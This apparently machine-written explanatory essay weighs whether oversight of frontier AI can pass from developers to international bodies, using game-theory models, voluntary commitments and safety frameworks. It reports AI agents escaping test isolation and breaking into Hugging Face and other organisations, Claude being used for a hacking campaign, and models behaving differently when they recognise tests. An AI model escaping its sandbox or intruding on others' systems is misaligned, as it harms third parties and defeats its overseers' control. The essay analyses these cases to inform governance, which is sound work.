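# Whether oversight of AI can be assigned to international bodies rather than left to developers

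## What human oversight of AI means and who can hold it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. A handful of companies train the most capable models (the programs at the core of products such as ChatGPT) and do most of the oversight themselves. They run most of the safety tests and decide what to publish about the results. In a preliminary report in 2026, a United Nations (UN) scientific panel found that developers largely design the evaluation methods themselves and that governments depend on what developers choose to disclose, according to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*.

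In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked UN member states to explore a new international institution for the most advanced models. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree by 2027 on a common framework backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

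"Oversight" covers at least three different activities, though, and an international body could take over some of them much more easily than others.

### Three activities under one name

Operational oversight is oversight by whoever runs a system, while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of one article of the European Union's AI Act, has the most detailed legal definition. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes some systems for identifying people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Human beings must be able to oversee such a system effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people in charge have to be able to:

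- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider either builds in the measures or tells the deployer which ones to apply. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, the measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

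*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers need to have the right information, notice and interpret it, and have the authority and practical means to act on it. People who have the responsibility but lack the means have only an illusion of control. In the paper's running example, set in a hospital, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can require retraining when patient reports point to a breach of the rules. Regulators and government are the outer layers of this scheme, which has no international layer.

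Supervision is oversight of a developer by an outside body that sets conditions, inspects and can impose consequences. It covers the company's conduct, including what the company does before any customer sees the product. The AI Act treats supervision separately from human oversight. It lists human oversight among the design requirements for high-risk systems, and covers the supervision of companies that provide general-purpose models in another section, alongside investigation and enforcement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly sets institutional oversight aside to focus on the people overseeing a running system.

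The third activity is deciding collectively whether anyone may train a model with a certain ability, and under what conditions. This differs from checking whether a company tested its model properly, which a supervisor can do. One developer cannot decide for its rivals what they may train, and one state can decide only for the companies it can regulate.

### An agent on a live network

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A company might give an agent access to its live network and ask it to find and repair security faults. Agents can do this kind of work very fast. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a hacking campaign in which intruders used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. People stepped in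 at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

An AI agent that issues three commands a second, for example, would issue 1,800 in the ten minutes it might take to reach an official in another country and explain the problem. Anyone who wants to stop a bad command has to see it in the logs as it happens and cut the agent's access at once. The operator has the logs and controls the access. A foreign inspector could in principle sit in the operator's control room with a second stop button, but the inspector would then be doing operational work from the operator's own screens and would probably miss about as much as the operator's employees do.

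Even the employee can't do much at this speed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until a person approves, from a switch, where the system goes ahead unless a person steps in. A gate on every command would slow the agent to human pace and remove most of the reason for using it. A switch only helps if someone sees the problem in time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for anyone to correct in the moment, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The equivalent for the network agent is a list of machines it may access and commands it may run, plus an automatic cut-off. They expect that setting controls in advance like this may remain workable for agents too fast and opaque for people to correct as they run.

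I think this helps the case for outside bodies more than it first appears to.

A limit set in advance is a kind of rule, so an outside body can write it, test before release whether a system keeps to it, and read the logs afterwards. Baum and Laux do not draw this conclusion. They also require that people be able to revise the limits while the system is in service, which counts against oversight by an outside body because it takes someone close to the system.

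A supervisor of the same company does not need to react within seconds. It could require the company to test the agent's hacking ability before anyone connects it to a network, keep complete logs, and report any serious incident within days. The collective decision about whether anyone should release agents that can break into well-defended networks unaided could take months. That decision requires no access to live logs, but it does require authority over everyone who might build such an agent.

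Operational oversight stays with the operator because the operator has the controls, but a case from July 2026 shows that this doesn't guarantee the operator will use them well. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had escaped their isolation from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the AI, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI recognised the breach as the work of its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

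### Who can hold oversight

The first possible overseer is the developer. OpenAI, for example, is a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. It ran the July tests and also investigated what went wrong.

Private evaluators also took part. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a research institute that studies what AI models can do, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two assumed in earlier accounts. An institute like METR has expertise but no legal power to demand access.

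National regulators have legal authority. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on how to meet Article 14. Some governments also run AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models without necessarily regulating anyone. At the regional level, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models.

A coalition of states led by Finland and Norway signed the September call. It is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

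The UN General Assembly established two relevant bodies in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced the preliminary report on developers' tests. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the panel's "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" but disputes that description, arguing that deciding what counts as a risk already involves political judgment.

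"The international community" can refer to several of these holders, and people who use the phrase rarely say which. Guterres used it in November for all the UN's member states, which is the most legitimate meaning but the hardest to act on. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called the UN "the sum of 193 member states" and described agreement among them as almost impossible. The phrase can also mean a coalition such as the September signatories, which can move faster but binds nobody outside it. More loosely, it can mean the UN's own forums and experts, who act under mandates from the states. It does not cover developers, private evaluators or single national regulators, even if they work internationally, or the European Commission, which speaks only for its own region.

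Some people want human oversight of AI to include more than governments. In July 2026, the UN launched a commission on AI whose members included heads of state and technology executives. Critics objected in an open letter that it had no one from civil society or academia.

### Five powers, from informing to halting

Knowing who oversees AI is of little use without knowing what the overseer may do. Five powers cover most of the proposals and existing arrangements, and each constrains a developer more than the one before it.

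| Power | What the holder can do | Example: a new model that may be able to hack networks unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gather evidence and publish it | Report how well the model breaks into test networks |
| Set standards | Write the tests, limits or procedures for developers to follow | Fix the test and the score that counts as dangerous |
| Inspect | Examine models, records or premises | Run the test on the developer's machines and read the logs |
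| Authorise | Decide whether a model may go ahead, and on what terms | Permit release to selected customers only |
| Halt | Stop work or use already under way | Order the end of a training run or the withdrawal of the model |

Whether an inspector needs the company's consent makes a large difference at every level of oversight. A company can withdraw an invited inspector's access if it dislikes the findings, but it cannot lawfully shut out an inspector who has a legal right of entry.

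The stronger powers also need a rule about which models they cover. One option is to count compute, the processing work used to train or run a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication). A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability, for instance in cyberattack, at which extra duties begin. This tracks the danger more closely, but nobody can measure a model's ability until the model is at least partly built. The September signatories want states to convene when models cross capability thresholds, but they did not say where the thresholds should lie.

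An international body can publish reports while requiring little of any state. Compulsory inspection is harder because of sovereignty, which is a state's legal authority over its own territory and companies, free of outside command unless it consents. States usually address this through delegation, in which a state grants a defined power to a body it does not control alone. States that accept nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have done this, and Accascina's opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) proposes the agency as a model for AI. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes a less intrusive role for the UN, which could at the least broker agreements between countries and at the most help enforceable legal instruments to spread.

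At present developers hold all five powers over their own systems, within the limits of national and regional law. Private evaluators inform the public and inspect where a developer lets them in, and the British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements. The European Commission can set requirements for general-purpose models, investigate their providers and enforce the rules in the EU market. National governments can go further. By Accascina's account, the United States used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The UN panel informs, the Global Dialogue gives states a place to talk, and the September coalition has made a request. Accascina found no multilateral body with technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.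 The November summit in Barbados produced a political appeal, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, and did not create such a body. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked there for an off-switch that her country could control itself, as a condition of buying any AI system.

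## The arguments for and against leaving oversight to developers

Developers currently hold all five powers over their own systems, and anyone who wants to transfer some of those powers to an international body has to explain why. Supporters of a transfer mostly rely on four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Developers judge their own product | A developer earns money by releasing a model. It also decides whether its tests show that the model is safe enough to release. People judge badly when they profit from one of the answers. | Someone with no stake in the release should do the checking. |
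| Competition punishes caution | Testing takes time and money. A developer that skips it gains on one that doesn't. The rivals answer to different governments. | Only a rule that binds all of them will keep them testing. |
| Harm crosses borders | A model built in one country can hurt people in another. Governments look after their own people first. | The countries at risk should share in the supervision. |
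| The people affected have no vote | People should have a say in decisions that put them in serious danger. Almost nobody outside a few companies and their home countries has one. | A body in which other countries have seats should do the supervising. |

A national regulator could address the concern about developers judging themselves without an international body. The competition argument supports an international rule only if the rival developers are subject to different governments. If they were all American, US regulation would be enough.

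### Judging one's own product

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to read an unclear test result favourably, and test results are often unclear. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) explains that testers mostly prompt a model and see what it does. This can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that the model lacks one. At the moment, the person who decides when testing has gone far enough usually works for the company that wants to launch the model.

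A common argument for leaving oversight to developers is that unsafe products cost their makers money. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think this depends on the industry. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media feeds, researchers still disagree about what harm they have done, and the companies have arguably neglected safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They add that even carmakers took decades to treat safety as their responsibility.

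### Two developers and an inspector

The competition argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose developers A and B are each about to release a model, and each can test it fully or skip the tests. The table gives A's profit first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A earns 1 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so skipping is the dominant strategy for both. Both skip and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. A mutual promise to test doesn't help, because each would still gain 1 by breaking it.

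An inspector who detects skipping with probability p and imposes a fine of F changes these payoffs. Skipping now earns 4 − pF against a rival that tests and 2 − pF against a rival that skips. Testing still earns 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is better in both once pF exceeds 1. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a fine of 3, for example, skipping earns 2.5 or 0.5, and both developers test.

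If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, the fine has to exceed 10, which is more than twice the best profit in the table. A company can't pay more than it owns, so if it owned only 4, no fine would work unless the chance of detection were above 25 percent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses nearly the same condition for companies that handle personal data, and treats improving detection as more effective than raising the fine. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding any given fault is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three yearly audits. With a 32 percent chance of detection, the fine for A and B would have to be a little over 3.1.

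Inspectors also respond to incentives. If inspections are expensive and the fine is high, an inspector may reason that developers will behave anyway and inspect less. In the simplest model, the inspector inspects just enough to leave a developer indifferent between testing and skipping, which here means that the detection rate p times the fine F equals 1. Doubling the fine from 2 to 4 then halves the detection rate from 50 to 25 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and reports that laboratory experiments partly support it. Higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts. A fixed duty to inspect would avoid the problem, since the inspection rate would no longer depend on whether each visit seemed worthwhile.

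Customers could in principle punish developers that skip testing, in place of a fine. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has a model in which a developer that ignores safety earns nothing if people find out. Under this rule, with no fine, A or B does better by testing if the chance of discovery exceeds 25 percent when its rival tests, or 50 percent when its rival doesn't. Customers who can't see the tests would find it hard to catch skipped testing that often.

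The argument for making oversight international starts with a regulator that binds only developer A. A has to test, while developer B can skip testing, so A earns 1 and B earns 4. Without regulation, A would have earned 2. A therefore has a good reason to lobby against the rule or move abroad, and A's government has a reason not to pass it. B can ignore the regulator unless the regulator also controls access to a market B wants to sell in.

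### What happens when the developers fear a disaster too

The example leaves out the possibility that skipping a test ends in disaster for the developer too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds its model around this risk and finds that teams still cut corners.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

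If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

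When μ = 2 and enmity is full, two teams run no risk of disaster, but five teams run a 60 percent risk. Halving the five teams' enmity cuts that risk to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between nations and merging teams into joint projects. An international body could do both without fining anyone, an option missing from the example of A and B.

The model's result about information is less favorable to inspection. With two teams, full enmity and the same μ, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability. It rises to 33 percent when each team knows its own and to 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. In this model, an inspector who published every developer's capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

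In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace this result to the assumption that the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. An inspector could also publish whether a developer had tested its model properly without revealing how capable the model was.

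Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance its capabilities while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing by both is no longer stable, and the firms can restrain each other. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

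This is the best theoretical case for leaving developers alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, a firm that can build up capabilities in secret can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Second, the firms count only their own lost profits, so they would still race if a danger looked small to them but enormous to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would hold back more readily if they took wider losses into account.

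There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

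The researchers found that pattern in an exploratory analysis after their planned analyses had failed, and the participants weren't running AI companies. If it also holds for developers, raising the fine may have less effect than the formula implies, and showing each developer that its rival is being careful may have more.

### Harm abroad and people without a vote

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them. They compare nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race, with nuclear power, which didn't. People living near the reactors bore the risks, and in many countries the backlash hindered the industry. They exclude military AI and cyberattacks on foreign countries from the comparison.

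Leaving oversight to developers works well for something like a faulty diagnostic tool in a hospital, but less well for agents with network access. The victim of OpenAI's escaped agents in July was another company, and an agent on the open internet can reach a server abroad about as easily as one nearby.

Rivalry between states could also make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an all-out race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety much harder. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rivalry has not visibly stopped regulation, citing the 700 AI bills that American state legislatures introduced in 2024. But they also say that talk of an arms race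 has focused on model development, which is the stage that international supervision would cover.

One argument against leaving oversight to developers is that most countries have no say in it, which is a problem even if everyone behaves well. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, Accascina objects that the US government alone decided who could use Anthropic's most capable model, although the technology affects people everywhere. He asks why the other 191 states should go without the safety testing that Britain and the United States already do. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, add that most states can't meaningfully regulate frontier AI and will end up importing rules they had no part in writing.

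UN seats belong to governments, however, and some governments don't answer to their own people either. The argument also justifies weaker powers than its supporters sometimes assume. The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would collect evidence, promote common testing standards and help governments regulate, but it would not license every model.

### Expertise, speed and abuse of power

An international inspector would need experts on frontier models and enough computing power to test them. Hausenloy and Dennis found in 2023 that a few private companies, mostly American, had most of both. They concluded that the UN should concentrate on building norms and consensus and leave technical regulation for later.

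Accascina proposes that the UN start with a small evaluation unit and ask the companies to extend to it the voluntary agreements they have with the British and American institutes. Those institutes show that public bodies can hire the expertise, and an international body could build it up with money and time. But voluntary agreements don't guarantee access. Guaranteeing it requires legal authority that only states can grant.

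The time it takes to negotiate international agreements is a serious objection to assigning oversight of AI to international bodies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that states took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and another eight to bring it into force. They add that 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 percent cut in tariffs in 1947, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut. Talks on a new technology tend to be slower when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments, and Cihon and colleagues think both are true of AI.

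Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states rather than wait for the United States and China. A coalition could begin sooner, pool evidence and give its members more of a voice. But if the leading developers' home countries stay out, their companies are free to skip testing while others test. Such a coalition does little to address the competition argument unless its members can make access to their markets depend on testing.

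The more powerful an oversight body is, the more people fear its abuse. An international panel that only published reports would worry few people, but control of a body that could halt any training run in the world would be valuable. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

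In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how government powers over AI could grow. To keep dangerous capabilities away from the public, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and probably license new releases. The next powerful digital technology would then lead to demands for the same controls. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of these controls to say in advance where they would stop.

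A treaty could reduce the risk that an international body would abuse its power by listing the body's powers and having them expire unless states renew them. A few companies and one or two governments already hold a great deal of power over who gets AI and on what terms. Spreading that power among more states could reduce the danger of abuse, although it would also make decisions slower.

### Suing and prosecuting instead

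AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, objected to the September 2026 call by 22 leaders, arguing that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, its director Matthias Spielkamp said that politicians had lost control of the companies, not of the technology. He argued that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking, and by holding developers liable. He said the reckless behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

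In Heute's *Haftstrafe für KI-Bosse?*, Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics in Hamburg, calls for prison sentences for AI executives whose systems cause harm. Her proposal would raise the penalty for causing harm using courts that already exist. Prison is a particularly strong penalty because a rich company can't pay it out of revenue.

Existing law has gaps, though. The American hacking statute punishes people who break in intentionally or knowingly, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out, and a company can say it didn't know what its agent would do. California has closed part of this gap by barring developers from arguing in civil cases that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) calls for a new corporate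 offence.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (Lagodinsky and Vogelezang, 2026) says that this leaves victims with an almost impossible burden of proof. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for liability rules in October.

Spielkamp is probably right that courts could act sooner than a treaty body. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI, according to Heute. But liability mostly takes effect after harm has happened, and it deters only a company that expects to survive and pay. It is weak protection against an accident that would cost more than the developer is worth, and it has no effect on a developer in a country whose courts won't act. Governments still have no reason to delay prosecutions, since they can enforce their own laws while they negotiate.

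### Defending society instead of controlling development

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should put most of their effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that whether a capability is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

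Their later essay adds that nuclear control had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Control that depends on a single bottleneck fails completely when someone gets around it. They also note that software has long been better than people at finding security flaws. Anyone could download this software, and defenders used it to repair their own systems.

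This is a strong argument against relying on control alone, but a weaker one against supervision. Kapoor and Narayanan object to the powers to authorise and halt. They support transparency and auditing, and say that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have done little about resilience so far. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and protecting them takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A poor country could find that harder than joining an inspection scheme. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that organisations trust a system with important tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. But in July, OpenAI's agents caused damage during testing, before anyone had adopted them.

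### One central body or several

Even people who accept international supervision disagree about whether it should be done by one organisation or by several with different members, rules and subjects. Cihon and colleagues compared the two approaches using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A central body has more influence than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. The treaty protecting the ozone layer, for example, encouraged replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Taking part in a single organisation is also cheaper, which matters to small states and charities that can't send experts to every meeting.

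A central international body is slow to create and hard to change. If it fails, it may damage the reputation of international governance, and if it survives without achieving anything, it can block better ideas. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. For example, negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval.

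When there are several bodies, states and companies can choose the one that suits them, which is called forum shopping. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property between organisations until it reached the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners used the same tactic when they took the landmine ban to a new forum and got a treaty.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be best, but that locking in a bad one would be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies coordinate by themselves. They also suggest that the real problem may be geopolitical, since the WTO worked with American support and institutional design can't replace such support.

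The competition argument supports centralising at least the minimum standard for testing. If A and B can each choose a supervisor, both will prefer the one least likely to catch them, and p falls. A common standard would prevent this, even if several bodies applied it. The arguments about harm and votes are less relevant to whether oversight should be centralised, because several organisations could share evidence and give states a voice as well as one could.

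### What theory cannot settle

The numbers for A and B are invented, and small changes to them produce a different problem. If a developer earns 2.5 instead of 4 by skipping tests while the other runs them, perhaps because customers distrust untested models, each developer does best by doing what the other does. Both testing and both skipping are then stable outcomes, and each developer mainly needs good evidence that the other is testing. If skipping instead carries a 20 percent chance of an accident that costs the developer 10, the expected loss of 2 has the same effect as a fine, and both developers test without an inspector.

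People who disagree about international supervision of AI often disagree about how likely accidents are and who would bear the losses. Developers have reason to be careful on their own if accidents are likely and would ruin the company that causes them, but not if the losses would fall on other people.

Nobody has measured the real payoffs. *To regulate or not* (2019) used modelling because there was too little data on AI races, and in 2026 Fudenberg and Koh still had to treat the level of danger as unknown. The profits from releasing a model a few months early are commercial secrets, and any estimate of the damage from a disaster is a guess.

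The detection rate is just as uncertain. It depends on what an inspector can see and how hard a developer tries to hide problems. Developers can also miss problems themselves, as OpenAI did with its own agents in July.

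## How developers have overseen themselves

Developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and outsiders have checked some of them. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty for breaking them. The security incidents of 2026 also provide evidence of how well OpenAI and Anthropic notice when their own models get out of control.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

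In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run a copy of it.

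In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three questions: whether the company tests its models itself, whether outsiders test them too, and whether the tests cover the listed risks. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

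The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what they could find in public. Seven of the eight commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. Some promises hardly applied to some companies, since a firm that mostly doesn't train models has few weights to guard. But the scorers left out press reports and leaks, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

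It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and they might have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behavior.

The companies can't be compared with similar developers that made no promises, or with similar developers under an international inspector, because there are none. Their record can therefore show where self-oversight failed, but not that another overseer would have done better.

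### How a safety framework works

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. For a model that may be able to hack networks, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company sets a threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.
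2. It tests the model during development and before release to see whether it has crossed the threshold.
3. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as refusing hacking requests, restricting who can use the model and guarding the weights more closely.
4. The company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

The Seoul commitments cover all four steps. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds. The same paper reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework by November 2025.

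Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the other 12 against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These scores look much worse than those for the White House commitments, but the two sets of scores measure different things.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Frameworks promised in Seoul, 2024 |
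|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 16 | 12 |
| What the scorers looked for | Public evidence that the company had kept its promises | Good risk-management practice in the framework |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle | Average of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could reach 54 percent just by adopting the best practices its peers already follow. They also found many of the commitments so vague that a reader couldn't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them, which is a serious fault in a document meant to fix decisions in advance.

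Even a precise threshold depends on the test used to check it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't test a model in every situation it might meet. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they know someone is checking. The tests still had some value, since models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

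The company also owns the framework and can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest in December 2025, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was voluntary, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission. If the pledge had been a term of a regulator's licence, Anthropic would have had to persuade the regulator to change it.

### The incidents of 2026

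According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

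Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the Australian case among the admissions that followed the news about Hugging Face.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how its Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that the company believed were sealed, then got into the systems of outside organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests went back to April. The disclosure came nine days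 after OpenAI's announcement.

Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that such a check could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers all internal use of the model. An international body that only approved releases would miss the same problems.

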